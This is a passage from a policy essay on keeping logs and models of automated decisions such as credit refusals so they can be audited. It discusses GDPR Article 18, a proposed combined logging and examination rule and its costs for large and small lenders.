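| CK, the Vienna phone customer | October 2019 at the latest | April 2020 at the latest | The expert's report, February 2022 |
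| An Uber driver deactivated in 2018 | December 2018 at the latest | June 2019 at the latest | The collective complaint, 2020 |

Metikoš adds that companies can use the procedure for reviewing trade secrets to stall, since the authorities and courts that carry it out are already overloaded. If the log is kept for only six months, the evidence can be deleted during the delay.

The 25-month minimum in American credit law would have preserved the mail-order customer's record until May 2021, a few weeks after his request. Keeping it until Austria's top court ruled in June 2026 would have required a separate duty to preserve evidence during a dispute. Article 18 of the GDPR partly provides such a duty, since it lets a person require a company to keep data about her that it would otherwise delete, if she needs them for a legal claim. But it covers only her own data, and an expert may also need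 the model and other people's scores.

### A combined rule and its cost

A combined rule could require a company to log every decision in enough detail to rerun it and trace where the inputs came from. A refused applicant would automatically receive the recorded facts and the main reasons. The company would keep the log and the model until the deadline for complaints had passed, and a request or complaint would stop it from deleting them. Once a year, an outside examiner would compare approval rates between groups and check the approval cut-off against repayment records.

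In the earlier review budget for a lender with 20,000 refusals a year, sending people their recorded facts raised the cost of reviewing appeals from €8,000 to €16,000 and the number of corrections from 75 to 150. If the examiner charges €15,000 a year and the letters and log cost another €2,000, the total is €33,000, or €1.65 per refusal. The 75 additional corrections therefore cost €25,000, or about €333 each, roughly half the cost per correction of reviewing every refusal that nobody had appealed. The examiner might find further problems, but the letters might also lead to more unjustified appeals than assumed.

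A lender with 500 refusals a year would have almost the same fixed costs but would correct only about two more mistakes, at roughly €9,200 each. Doshi-Velez and colleagues similarly warn that requiring explanations all the time could put smaller companies at a disadvantage. Small lenders often buy their models, so a regulator could have one examiner test a supplier's model using logs from all the lenders that use it, and split the bill among them.

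The rule could require suppliers of rented language models to keep each version available for as long as their customers must keep records. If a supplier refused, the employer would have to use a model it can download and store itself.
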